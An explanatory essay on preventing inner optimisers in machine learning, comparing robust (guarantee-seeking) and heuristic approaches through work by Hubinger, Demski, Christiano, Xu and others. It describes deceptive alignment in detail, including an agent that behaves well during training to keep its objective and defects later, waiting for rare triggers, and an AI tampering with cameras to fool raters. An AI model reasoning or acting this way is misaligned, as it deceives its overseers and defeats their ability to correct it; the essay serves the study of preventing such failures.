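# Robust and heuristic approaches to preventing inner optimisers in learned systems

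## What an inner optimiser is, and two ways to guard against one

Machine learning produces programs by search. A developer picks a family of possible programs, usually all the settings of the weights in one neural network, and a score for how well a program does on some training data. An algorithm such as gradient descent then adjusts the weights step by step to improve the score. Developers don't write the resulting program by hand, and nobody can yet fully explain how a large network works.

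Such a search can find programs that themselves search. A chess network, for example, might compare possible moves internally and output the one that rates best by a standard stored in its weights. If that standard differs from the developer's score, the network could do well throughout training and afterwards work competently towards something nobody intended. AI safety researchers have proposed many ways to prevent this, but they disagree about what such a method should deliver. Some want an argument from stated assumptions that the harm will not happen. Others look for changes to training, testing and inspection that make it less likely.

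### Search inside a trained model

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced most of the subject's vocabulary. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through settings of the weights. It is called the base optimiser because it produces the model, and the score it improves is the base objective. If the resulting model is also an optimiser, the paper calls it a "mesa-optimizer", with "mesa" chosen as the opposite of "meta"; "inner optimiser" is a plainer name for the same thing. Its inner objective is the standard it uses to choose among its outputs. This standard emerges as training finds a model with a good score, and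 no programmer specifies it.

Whether a system is an inner optimiser depends on what happens inside it, so its behaviour alone cannot settle the question. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are like the bottle cap in this respect. A network is an inner optimiser when the algorithm it runs is a search. The term refers to the network itself, not to a small agent somewhere inside it.

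Why would training ever favour such a thing? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose a task comes in N varieties, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimiser has P bits of optimisation power to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Building a model that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) of those bits. The base optimiser must spread the remainder, P − f(x), over all N varieties, whereas the model can direct its own search entirely at the variety in front of it. Each variety therefore receives

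(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. An extra bit of searching by the model pays for itself as long as it costs fewer than N bits of training, so the pull towards an inner optimiser grows with the variety of the task. For tic-tac-toe, which a handful of fixed rules solves perfectly, there is no such pull. The authors admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications, and in 2019 they expected inner optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the day, though researchers have since reported signs of planning inside trained networks.

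### Two problems, and a model that hides one of them

The paper separates two problems. The first is an inner optimiser arising when nobody wanted one. A strong search can settle on actions far more extreme than the developer had in mind, even if its objective matches the base objective, because the base objective may be a poor measure of what people want. The second is an inner optimiser arising with the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of matching the inner objective to the base objective the inner alignment problem, and contrast it with outer alignment, the task of choosing a base objective that captures the programmers' intentions. A developer who could reliably prevent inner optimisers from arising would have no inner objective to align.

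A wrong objective can survive training because training scores a model's behaviour, not the objective behind it. In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in the training mazes is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the red objects and navigate as skilfully as before. The paper calls such an inner optimiser pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

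Deceptive alignment is a more worrying special case, in which the model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different objective later. The paper illustrates it with a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's inner objective is to reach corner B in as many of its five runs as possible. Training can change the agent's weights only after each of the first two runs. If the agent goes to B during training, gradient descent replaces its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the other three. An agent that knows all this therefore does best by its own objective by appearing to pursue the base objective until training ends.

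Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this. First, the model's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights. Otherwise the model would go to B at once, and training would correct it. Second, the model must have some grasp of the base objective and of the fact that training selects for it. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point, though it need not be able to tell when. An agent in the grid that could not tell which run it was in would still do best by going to B at random, somewhat more than half the time. A more capable model might wait for an event too rare to come up in training, or for one that nobody can produce there, such as being shown the factors of a number too large for present-day computers to factorise.

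### The four-step argument

Stories like these make the danger plausible. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski (2021) objects to dealing with that danger by finding the flaw in each story. For instance, he had met people who thought a network trained only to predict text was safe because it did not fit the comparison with evolution, which produced goal-seeking animals. Demski sees the stories as illustrations and thinks the difficulty lies in a much simpler argument. That argument uses the word "malign" for any model that would cause serious harm if somebody used its outputs, whether or not the model contains a search.

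1. A rich space of possible models contains malign inner optimisers, even if they take up only a small fraction of it.
2. A powerful search of that space returns only models from another very small fraction, those that score very well.
3. Some malign inner optimisers score very well, so the two fractions overlap.
4. There is therefore some chance that training returns a malign inner optimiser.

The argument doesn't depend on evolution, rewards or a theory of how deception develops. Because it is so general, it doesn't give a probability. If the overlap is tiny compared with the supply of harmless high scorers, the chance might be negligible, but the four steps don't show whether it is. Demski puts the word "malign" in brackets throughout, which separates the paper's two problems. A method that aims to avoid all inner optimisers has to defeat the argument without the word, while a method that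 tolerates harmless ones only has to defeat the argument with it.

Methods of preventing inner optimisers can act on the space of possible models, on how those models are scored, or on the search through them. A cap on how much computation a model may do aims to keep inner optimisers out of the space. A preference for simple or fast programs leaves the space unchanged but alters the ranking within it, in the hope that malign optimisers will rank below harmless rivals because they take more description or computation. Adversarial training also aims to lower the scores of malign optimisers. Developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train on them, so a model that misbehaves on those inputs scores worse. Other changes to training act on the search. Many models may fit the data equally well, and the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to return some models rather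 than others, determines which one the developer gets.

Another approach is to accept every premise of the argument and guard against the malign model that results. If a system acts only when several plausible models agree, a single malign model cannot cause an action by itself. Inspecting a network's internals or proving something about its behaviour might also expose a malign model after training but before anyone relies on it.

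Some researchers would classify these failures differently. In a comment under Demski's post, John Wentworth argues that an objective has no definite meaning apart from the data. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" in the scoring rule has exactly the same effect as swapping them in the dataset, so if a bad scoring rule is an outer failure, bad data must be one too. By that reasoning, the red doors are an outer problem. Demski replies that a problem can be both inner and outer, and that somebody has to solve it whatever it is called. He seems right, at least for prevention, since the four steps don't use the distinction.

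### What each approach would let a developer assert

The two approaches are easiest to tell apart by what they would let a developer claim. The robust approach aims to show that, under stated assumptions, a harmful inner optimiser will not arise or act in the system, or that the probability of one doing so is below a stated figure. Demski asks for arguments of this kind when he writes of "robust safety arguments". The heuristic approach supports a weaker claim, that the developer has trained, tested and inspected the system in ways that give reason to think a harmful inner optimiser is less likely than it would otherwise have been. This claim may rest on a great deal of evidence, but it puts no limit on the remaining risk.

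The same technique can support either the weaker or the stronger claim. Adversarial training supports the weaker claim when a team searches for bad inputs and fixes the model's behaviour on those it finds. It would support the stronger claim if somebody could also show that no bad inputs were left. The stronger claim also depends on its assumptions. If a bound rests on an assumption that fails for real networks, it gives no guarantee about them. People disagree about whether to insist on a bound at all.

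Two terms can mislead. Hubinger and colleagues call an inner optimiser "robustly aligned" when its objective agrees with the base objective across all sorts of inputs. That term describes a model, whereas "robust approach" describes a kind of argument. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, uses the more misleading term, "heuristic argument", to mean a formal estimate of how a network will behave. Such an estimate is weaker than a proof and open to revision when new considerations come in. ARC's heuristic arguments belong to the robust approach because their purpose is to quantify the chance of catastrophic behaviour.

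### Why a low error rate is not enough

Learning theory has many results that bound a model's average error on new data, but these don't establish the stronger statement because they don't limit which decisions the errors fall on. Suppose a system makes one error per million decisions, or ten errors over ten million decisions, and that ten of those decisions are critical, meaning that a wrong answer would be a catastrophe. If the errors fall at random, the chance that any of them hits a critical decision is about one in a hundred thousand. A malign model that chooses when to err can make all ten errors on the ten critical decisions while keeping the same error rate.

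Demski argues that someone may have good grounds to trust a learner that follows Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to make predictions but not decisions, because a few rare mistakes can ruin a plan if an adversary picks them. In the comments, he says that existing statistics can handle questions about a learner's averages and long-run frequencies, but he thinks questions about one-time events call for new concepts. Weighting errors by the harm they do doesn't solve the problem, since a developer still has to average that harm over some chosen set of situations, and the learner may face others. Deceptive alignment makes the problem worse because a deceptively aligned model may make no errors while anyone is measuring.

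A strong enough bound on a system's error rate would guard against an inner optimiser. If a developer could show that the system will err at most once per billion decisions in real use, the chance of even one error in ten million decisions would be at most one per cent, however cleverly a malign model timed it. This requirement is severe, and the hard part is showing that the bound holds for the decisions the system will really face.

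### Choosing what to rule out

Proving that a system contains no inner optimiser requires a precise definition, and "internal search" is too vague. Hubinger and colleagues note that the lack of a formal specification of optimisation hampers attempts at verification. Demski therefore proposes using an operational definition, a precise stand-in for the unwanted behaviour. He calls a stand-in "tight" if it includes more than necessary, so that ruling it out also rules out the unwanted behaviour. The opposite is a leaky stand-in, which could fail to cover some harmful models.

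He lists four candidates and does not claim that the list is complete. The simplest is generalisation accuracy, which treats a model that turns harmful after release as a model that makes errors on new data. A sufficiently strong guarantee against errors is also a guarantee against harmful ones, and the approach connects with a large body of existing theory. But it is wasteful, because a proof would have to limit trivial errors as well as disastrous ones to rates like the one in a billion above.

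Importance-weighted accuracy fixes this by weighting each error by how much harm it does. In the earlier example, a model that made its errors on the ten critical decisions would get a terrible score instead of a nearly perfect one. But somebody has to know beforehand which decisions matter in order to set the weights, and a malign model might find one that nobody had marked.

The remaining two candidates concern how a model works. One is significant inference during deployment. If an inner optimiser has to plan, limiting a network's layers or running time might prevent it from doing so. The other is explicit representation of goals, on the idea that a model can competently pursue an unintended goal in new situations only if it stores that goal in some compact form, not merely as habits for particular cases. Demski leaves open whether either is tight. A network that had memorised one disastrous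 response to one rare input would still be malign, even though it would do little inference and might store no goal.

All four candidates are meant to prevent harm that a model could do through its ordinary outputs after release. Demski sets aside the danger that a model might interfere with its hardware during training, which a bound on output errors would not cover.

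## Should researchers demand a guarantee?

Demski's stand-ins are useful only to someone who wants to prove something about them, and not everyone thought proof was the right aim. People argued about this in May 2021, largely in the comments under his post. Most of his critics there shared his worry about inner optimisers but disagreed with him about what would count as progress.

According to *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, the core of the problem is that nobody can show that training will not return a malign optimiser, or even that the probability of this is tiny, even though researchers know a great deal about learning from data. Demski concludes that researchers know hardly anything about how a base optimiser relates to the inner optimisers it might produce. They can't argue firmly that the two objectives will match or that they won't.

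### Rebutting a story

One of the conversations that led Demski to object to work on particular stories was about what he calls the developmental story. In it, a model picks up an objective early in training that merely correlates with the base objective. As the model learns more about the world, it improves its score by becoming deceptive, and its objective stays wrong. The other person wanted to intervene early by giving the model a strong preference for cooperation, for example, or a low tolerance for risk, since catastrophic actions are probably risky. Controlling a model's objective precisely might be hopeless, but steering it roughly looked feasible.

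Demski answered that even a coarse push relies on some known link between what the developer rewards and what the model ends up pursuing, and nobody has established one. He then offered a story of his own, in which the two objectives are unrelated, though he later thought this might have been a mistake. The rest of the conversation was about whether that story was plausible.

He thought people had made a similar mistake when they concluded that text predictors were safe because they did not fit the comparison with evolution. Nobody knows when inner optimisers arise, and formal tools have not settled the question.

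The same logic applies to both examples. Demski claims that nobody can rule out malign optimisers. Refuting one story about how they arise doesn't refute that claim, because they might arise in some other way. It would refute the case for claiming that they will arise, if the story were the only reason to believe it.

In detailed comments on the post, Adam Shimi said he thought Demski had overstated the disconnect between the inner and base objectives. Shimi argued that there must be some connection, because the inner objective comes out of the base objective, the training data and the bias of the learning method. Demski agreed and narrowed his claim to say that nobody has strong grounds for specific predictions about inner objectives from the details of training, at least for the kinds of training people use in practice.

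### A worry needs a reason

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised a more basic difficulty. Researchers can't work on every possibility that nobody can rule out. He argued that without a plausible case that malign optimisers will arise, being unable to rule them out is no reason to prioritise doing so. He called this mistake "privileging the hypothesis", which means singling out one possibility for attention before there is evidence to favour it over the others.

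Ngo also doubted that formal tools suited the subject. They would be little help in writing a constitution for a new country or predicting what a particular person will do, and they have not worked well in psychology generally. In his view, quantitative understanding has to build on qualitative understanding, so the less people know about inner optimisers, the more they should concentrate on understanding them qualitatively.

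Demski conceded much of this, including that he had put too much weight on the missing argument and that there has to be some positive reason to worry. His own reason was essentially the four-step argument, which Ngo accepted as a statement of the core concern, with some reservations about the concept of an inner optimiser. Demski still regarded most of the more specific stories as illustrations.

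The concession is more important than either of them suggested. If the worry rests on a positive case, evidence about that case is relevant again. Showing that malign optimisers tend to score worse than harmless models on some kind of task would weaken one of the case's premises, even without a proof that none would ever score well. Demski's complaint still holds against people who attack only the illustrations.

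Demski and Ngo still disagreed more about formal methods. Demski agreed that his attempts at formal work had so far run into difficulties that informal thinking might help with. He said he was pessimistic about work that tries to block plausibility stories, and had not meant to dismiss informal or experimental research in general. But he remained optimistic that people could already define formal problems worth working on, and thought several directions were under-explored. Ngo said he still couldn't tell what that optimism was based on.

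Koen Holtman, in another comment, gave a reason to try formalising even if the attempt fails. In his experience, a formal definition seldom captures everything people meant by the informal term, but the attempt exposes ambiguities in it, which is often how progress happens. He had also watched discussions of "inner alignment failure" stall because every participant rejected everyone else's definition. He advised picking one formal problem from the cloud Demski had described and seeing where it led. This seems sensible, and it fits Ngo's view better than it first appears to, since a failed definition can add to qualitative understanding.

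### Progress without a guarantee

Evan Hubinger, who was first author on the 2019 paper that introduced the vocabulary, disagreed with Demski about the main point. Hubinger thought it was that whatever inductive bias developers use in practice will probably favour malign models. This is a claim about likelihood, and the arguments for it might no longer apply if training changed. He would consider it significant progress if somebody constructed a training process that avoided the known arguments for a malign bias, though he granted that addressing only the arguments people can think of might not be enough.

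Suppose a developer changes a training method so that it no longer rewards deception in any way that researchers have thought of. In Hubinger's view, this makes a malign model less likely, by however much the known incentives contributed to the risk. By Demski's original standard, the change is little progress, because there is still no argument that rules out a malign model. Hubinger's standard is easier to apply to real systems, but nobody knows how much of the risk the known incentives account for.

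Demski did not contest this part of the reply. He said he hoped to spend less of his full write-up arguing about "the main point" and more of it describing the various problems.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how people might build AI that works like the brain, suggested reasoning from what training rewards. He generally expects a trained model to do things that the training signal rewards directly, things that help with those or accompany them, and things simple enough to appear by chance. If an unwanted behaviour fits none of these descriptions, there is reason not to expect it. For example, if a network started with random weights and was trained for a high score at Pac-Man, he would be very surprised to look inside it and find that it was calculating billions of digits of π and had learned nothing about Pac-Man. His surprise would be reasonable even though nobody has proved that this can't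 happen.

The example also helps answer Ngo's first objection. A network that only calculates π would score terribly at Pac-Man, so there is no reason to expect training to produce one. A malign optimiser differs from this and the many other possibilities that nobody can formally exclude, because it might score very well.

Byrnes did not claim that his method rules out inner optimisers. He thinks that almost any training procedure gives some incentive for internal search, and that anyone arguing from incentives may overlook a way in which a behaviour helps. A model whose goal is a high Pac-Man score can earn the same reward as one whose goal is to make paperclips and which gets a high score as a means to that. Another commenter, Ofer, added that the π example is convincing partly because Pac-Man is so simple. With a complex environment and a much larger network, he would not be surprised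 to find impressive computations unrelated to the intended task.

Byrnes hoped to establish something narrower. He argued that certain kinds of predictive learning don't reward a model for searching over plans that act on the world. If models that do this are also improbable, the worst to expect from an inner optimiser there is a poor choice of prediction method, which would make the system less capable but not dangerous. Demski replied that training doesn't penalise this search either, so a model that plans could deceptively use its planning to predict well and score as highly as a model that doesn't plan. Byrnes would also need to show that such models are not simple, and arguments of that sort have their own problems.

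They also disagreed about how much developers could leave to checks after training. Byrnes assumed that developers would need to verify a system before release, and that this check would catch a malign system however it had become malign. Demski pointed out that the developers might be vulnerable before the check. A check might also find some kinds of misalignment but miss purposeful deception, which adapts to the measures in place. In that case, the check would work only if an earlier measure had kept deceptive optimisers out. This is a good reason to care about prevention, but not enough reason to insist on proof.

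### Assuming the worst

In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021), who founded ARC, tries to deal with uncertainty about what networks learn by assuming the worst. He is concerned with egregious misalignment, his term for AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for avoiding it depend on facts about how networks generalise and how they change with size, and he would like one that works whatever those facts turn out to be. He therefore looks for a training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. The algorithm must also be competitive, since developers would have little reason to adopt a safe method that left them far behind.

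Christiano alternates between proposing an algorithm and looking for a story in which it fails. One simple proposal is to train a model to predict what a set of cameras will show after a given series of actions, ask people to rate the predicted videos, and have the AI search for plans whose videos would get high ratings. In the failure story, the model predicts events better than the raters can. Under some plans, the AI gathers resources in ways that people can't see, then uses them to tamper with the cameras so that the videos look wonderful. These videos can look better than any future the AI could really bring about, so the search selects one of these plans. Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but he rejects the algorithm because the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world.

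Failure stories need scrutiny too. Imitative generalisation, a later proposal, involves searching for a predictive model that people can understand. Christiano imagined it failing because the AI learned to model the world atom by atom, while nothing in training favoured an account of how the atoms relate to the things people care about. This story was inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed low-level simulation of a situation that includes the computer itself. He then made the story more realistic by imagining a model that was merely simpler than human concepts or alien to them. The same difficulty arose without the contradiction, so he went back to looking for a better algorithm.

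Christiano relies on stories as much as the people Demski criticised, but he puts the burden of proof on the claim that an algorithm is safe. He rejects an algorithm if he can find one plausible story of how it fails, and if that story is refuted, he looks for another. At best, he expects to end up with convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a plausible failure story, rather than a literal proof of safety. People trust a cipher that nobody has managed to break for similar reasons. Such evidence could justify a good deal of confidence, but it doesn't quantify the chance of failure, so it falls short of the bound that the robust approach aims for.

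He guessed that there was a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a strategy that met his test. If the search failed, he thought it would probably turn up simple cases in which egregious misalignment felt inevitable, which would be worth knowing. He also saw perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter. Despite his method's worst-case standard, he therefore wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel, and he expected the applied effort to end up larger by orders of magnitude.

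Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, argues that there are several distinct reasons to assume the worst and that people often conflate them. One is the wish to solve a problem as generally as possible. A commenter on the post adds that the worst case is often far easier to think about than any realistic one, and that the only simpler assumption is that the problem never comes up.

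It matters why a researcher assumes the worst case. If the assumption is there to make reasoning easier, a failure story reveals a gap in an algorithm but is little evidence of how often the algorithm would fail in practice. If it is there because a malign model may choose when to make its errors, the developer should expect to meet the worst case. Christiano's argument for speed and toy cases relies on the first reason, while Demski's point about rare errors relies on the second. Someone who confuses the two could mistake a convenient assumption for a prediction of disaster.

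These positions all date from 2021. Christiano later worked on both approaches. The notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* describe research on a new proof system that might explain a model's behaviour. They also describe him as leading a push for laboratories to adopt responsible scaling policies, which tie further development to safeguards.

### Two bets

An example with invented numbers shows how two people could agree about the odds of success and still choose different research. Suppose a number of AI systems each carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophic failure, independently of the others. Bet A, research towards a guarantee, has a 5 per cent chance of removing the risk from every system. Bet B, research on better training and testing, has an 80 per cent chance of halving each system's risk to 10 per cent. Either bet achieves nothing if it fails.

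If nobody makes either bet, the chance that at least one of n systems fails is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. On average, bet A reduces this chance by 0.05 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), and bet B reduces it by 0.8 × (0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ).

| Systems | Chance of at least one failure with neither bet | The same chance if bet B succeeds | Expected cut from bet A | Expected cut from bet B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 1 point | 8 points |
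| 10 | 89% | 65% | 4.5 points | 19 points |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 5 points | 0.4 points |

For a single system, bet B is eight times as good as bet A. It is still much better for ten systems, but bet A becomes better at twenty-six. By fifty systems, halving each system's risk barely helps, because at least one will almost certainly fail anyway. Only a method that nearly eliminates the risk makes much difference to the chance that none fail.

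This result depends heavily on treating one failure as just as bad as ten, which is right if the first failure ends everything. If people could survive each failure and wanted as few as possible, bet B would be better for any number of systems. With fifty systems, it would cut expected failures from ten to six, while bet A would cut them only to nine and a half.

It is also doubtful that the systems would fail independently. Systems that share a training method probably share its flaws. Demski himself, discussing a proposal to compare many trained models, thinks that doubts about a method's safety apply almost equally to every run of it. In the extreme case, either all the systems fail or none do, so fifty systems carry the same risk as one, and bet B is again ahead by eight points to one.

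The example also leaves out learning. At a 20 per cent risk, the first failure comes on average with the fifth system, and at 10 per cent with the tenth. Bet B therefore tends to delay the first failure, and if that failure is survivable, engineers might find its cause and make later systems safer. *AI risk intro 2*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Christiano's reason not to count on this. He observes that people usually solve technical problems by fixing failures as they occur. But developers can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing may force them to solve it until it is too late. Deceptive alignment would make the problem harder, because a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to defect produces no early failures to learn from.

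Researchers can also try more than one approach, and try each more than once. If eight attempts in a row each halved the risk, the chance of any failure among fifty systems would fall below 5 per cent. Heuristic methods could therefore together provide nearly what a guarantee would, if each one removed risk that the others had left. That might not happen if they all missed the same kind of model.

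The result also depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure. If bet A had a 25 per cent chance of success, the bottom of Christiano's range, it would already be ahead at ten systems, by 22 points to 19. But his range was for a strategy with no visible way to fail, which is easier to find than a strategy with no risk.

### Whether a guarantee is available

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, would put the odds of bet A very low. He argues that nobody can reliably build or certify a complex system that will meet a given alignment target across open-ended conditions of use. Among other evidence, he cites Agarwal (2026), who shows that checking whether a system has some alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard for ordinary feed-forward networks, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is undecidable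 for architectures that can run any program, so no procedure can always give the right answer. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot in general certify such a property when the range of inputs is unlimited.

Yet Großmann also warns that rare failures can add up to a substantial risk at large scale, which is why bet B does so badly with fifty systems. He concludes that AI safety is a continuing task that involves political and institutional measures as well as technical ones. He contrasts this with the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants all AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem. Anyone who shares Großmann's view of the odds of solving it would expect the stop to be permanent.

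Großmann's hardness results are weaker evidence against the robust approach than they may seem. They concern a general procedure that must work on every network, and he acknowledges that they don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. A developer needs an argument about only one system, and can choose a design and training method that make the argument easier. Demski would also accept an argument that catastrophe is very improbable, which doesn't require certainty about every input.

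## Preferring simple or fast programs

Machine learning already favours simple models, because they tend to predict new data better. If every malign optimiser were more complex than some harmless model that scored just as well, a developer could strengthen this preference until training never returned a malign one. Such a gap in complexity is intuitively plausible, because a harmless predictor only has to describe the world, while an inner optimiser must also store a goal and make plans, and a deceptive one must also work out when to act.

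In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski says that someone once used this argument against one of his concerns, and he calls it "exactly wrong". He agrees that a reliable gap in complexity would solve the problem, since developers could take the simplest model that fits the data, which is roughly what they want to do anyway. But he objects that nobody knows how to show that the gap exists. Whether it exists may also depend on whether complexity is measured by the number of bits needed to write a program down, the number of steps needed to run it, or a combination of the two.

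### The shortest program

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that takes the preference for short programs to its limit. It gives every program that a universal computer could run a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the program's length in bits, so ten extra bits cut the weight about a thousandfold. To predict the next bit after 0101, it compares the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with the total for those that print 01011. No computer can carry out the whole calculation, but if a preference for short programs excluded malign optimisers in general, it should exclude them in Solomonoff induction.

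The method has a strong guarantee of average accuracy. If each prediction is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and a program of K bits produces the data, the method's total score can never fall more than K bits behind that program's. But nothing limits where the losses fall. Giving a one-in-a-million chance to something that then happens loses about 20 bits, so if K is eight million, or about a megabyte, the guarantee allows 400,000 such mistakes.

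Christiano argued in 2016 that someone could exploit Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) develops the argument at length. Suppose a person uses the method to predict what somebody will type next. One program that predicts this simulates the typist and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then locates the typist. The second may be shorter, because a universe can have simpler starting conditions than a room and the method ignores running time. A third program simulates a different, simpler universe, in which intelligent beings evolve, simulate our universe and output what the typist types. If the third program is the shortest, beings with their own aims control part of the prediction. They have a reason to predict accurately until somebody relies on the method for an important decision, and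 then to change the answer.

Xu compares this to a version of Python in which the programmer must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and call the command that executes quoted text. Any safety features in the modified language would be useless, because nearly every short program would bypass them.

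Xu also estimates that Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, takes about four bytes to specify in a suitable language. He guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take eight more, and a rule for reading off the output another two. Allowing for error, he puts a universe with intelligent life at 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, he thinks specifying that somebody is using this method, in this programming language, for an important decision takes at least a million bytes. A program that predicts the decision well needs that information anyway, so including the extra universe adds little to its length.

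The beings can also concentrate their efforts. Xu guesses that they would care about only one in a million to one in a billion of the universes they might predict, and one in a thousand of the decisions made there. Ignoring the rest multiplies their weight on those decisions by a billion to a trillion, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits. These figures are very rough, and nobody has shown that eight bytes can produce intelligent life. But the argument requires only one such universe that is simple compared with other programs that predict equally well.

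The obvious objection, made by Demski's acquaintance, is that a program that predicts correctly and later turns malign should be longer than one that just keeps predicting correctly. Xu replies that the program specifies the laws of a universe, and the beings who arise there work out the strategy for themselves, so the program needs no instruction to turn malign. This seems right, and it shows why adding up the parts of a malign model can overstate its length. But it doesn't show that the shortest program that predicts correctly is one that specifies another universe.

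Another objection is that simulating other universes takes a lot of computing power, which the beings might prefer to use for something else. Xu answers that the amount needed is roughly fixed, while the number of universes to influence is large. Beings with opposite aims might also cancel out each other's influence, though a single simple universe could dominate a given decision because a universe's weight falls exponentially with the length of its program.

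The discussion *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a harder objection. To manipulate the method, the beings have to understand what it will predict, even though they are only a small part of what it computes. The argument therefore requires that understanding the method well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. One participant replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. That makes a gap plausible in general, but nobody has shown that one exists in this case.

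### Planning at little extra cost

A more ordinary version of the same problem applies to networks, even though nobody will train one that simulates a universe. A model that predicts human writing has to represent how people pursue goals, because that affects what they write. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* points out that an inner optimiser in such a model may not need extra bits for planning or for its goal, because it can reuse what the model already needs for prediction. A deceptive model would also need to know how developers train and test AI systems, but this may not take extra bits either, because text describes that too.

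*How complex are myopic imitators* gives a simplified account of how developers train language models. Training on a large dataset first gives the model a store of reusable functions that describe the world. Further training then adds an algorithm that calls these functions to produce the output. Because the model already has the functions, the added complexity of a candidate algorithm depends only on the algorithm's own length. The paper assumes that training selects an algorithm on simplicity alone, but notes that the order in which a real network learns things might also matter.

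Suppose a planner would take 50,000 bits to write from scratch, but a model that already contains one can call it and name a goal in 20 bits. A malign variant of that model is then only 20 bits more complex than the harmless one, but Solomonoff's weighting still gives it only about a millionth of the harmless model's weight. The disadvantage shrinks if there are many variants. A thousand malign variants, each produced by a different 20-bit addition, would together have about a thousandth of the harmless model's weight.

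Demski suspects that inserting a fairly short string of code could turn any model into a treacherous one. If so, malign models need not be much longer than harmless ones. But adding code still makes a model longer, so this argument doesn't show that the shortest model is malign. Demski has a separate reason not to rely on the shortest model. Even if Occam's razor suits the problem well, it only supports thinking that one of the shortest models is correct, and the data may rule out the harmless ones first. This is also a reason to consult several plausible models instead of only the simplest.

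Complexity might still give a guarantee against inner optimisers for some tasks. Demski suggests looking for tasks that have nothing in common with the workings of agents, or that are clearly simpler than the world as a whole. In such tasks, an inner optimiser's planner and knowledge would add their full complexity to the program. Predicting text is about as unlike these tasks as possible.

### The smallest circuit

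The beings in Xu's argument can exist only because the method ignores running time. Christiano thought the problem with Solomonoff induction came from too much computation, and suspected that selecting purely for efficiency would avoid it. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", meaning a predictor that predicts well only because this serves its own goals. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that each operate once per run, so the number of gates measures how much computation the circuit does.

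He suspected that the answer was no. Suppose a circuit considers on every run whether to predict well and concludes that it should. Replacing that reasoning with the fixed answer "yes" would give a circuit that makes the same predictions with fewer gates, so the original was not the smallest. The new circuit could also never decide to stop predicting well.

This argument is hard to turn into a proof. The reasoning about whether to cooperate might be tangled up with the useful calculation, or even encrypted. Then no efficient procedure can turn the circuit into a smaller one, so a proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to build it. Christiano didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because realistic learning methods also favour short descriptions. For example, a neural network may apply the same weights in many places, which keeps its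 description short even when it does a lot of computation. But he hoped that studying an easy version of the problem would lead to concepts for the harder ones.

The smallest circuit for a hard problem will probably be a sophisticated algorithm rather than a lookup table too simple to think. A table for n binary inputs needs 2ⁿ entries, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs, and any algorithm that needs fewer gates is smaller than the table. As Demski points out, textbook AI consists largely of algorithms that avoid exponential calculations.

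Two counterexamples add to the problem, one by Hubinger and one by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents. Hubinger's appears in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019).

1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B works by learning. It searches for a good policy for the task in front of it, then runs that policy. Call this circuit the learner.
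2. Assume that for at least one of the tasks, the policy that the learner finds and runs is deceptive.
3. Merge the tasks into one. Each run begins with a random choice of one of the original tasks, all equally likely, and never leaves that task.
4. A circuit's expected score on the merged task equals its average score on the original tasks. The smallest circuit that scores at least B on the merged task is therefore the learner.
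5. The merged task includes the one that leads the learner to a deceptive policy. The smallest circuit for a single task can therefore behave deceptively.

The merging is only a routine step. A commenter on the post noticed that the proof doesn't depend on what "deceptive" means, so it would work for any other property, and that it doesn't require the learner to search. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general. He had included the details about search because they make the two assumptions believable, and the whole result depends on those assumptions.

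The first assumption is that learning can be the most efficient way to solve a set of tasks. Hubinger has in mind tasks such as classifying an image using training data supplied with it. For a few such tasks, a table of stored answers would be more efficient. But the table grows with every new task and a learning algorithm does not, so the learning algorithm is eventually smaller. Another commenter objected that people use machine learning because they can't write down the solution directly, and that a direct solution would be faster if they could find it. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to see what would beat a search such as gradient descent. The commenter agreed that a table would lose in that case, but still expected good heuristics to beat a search.

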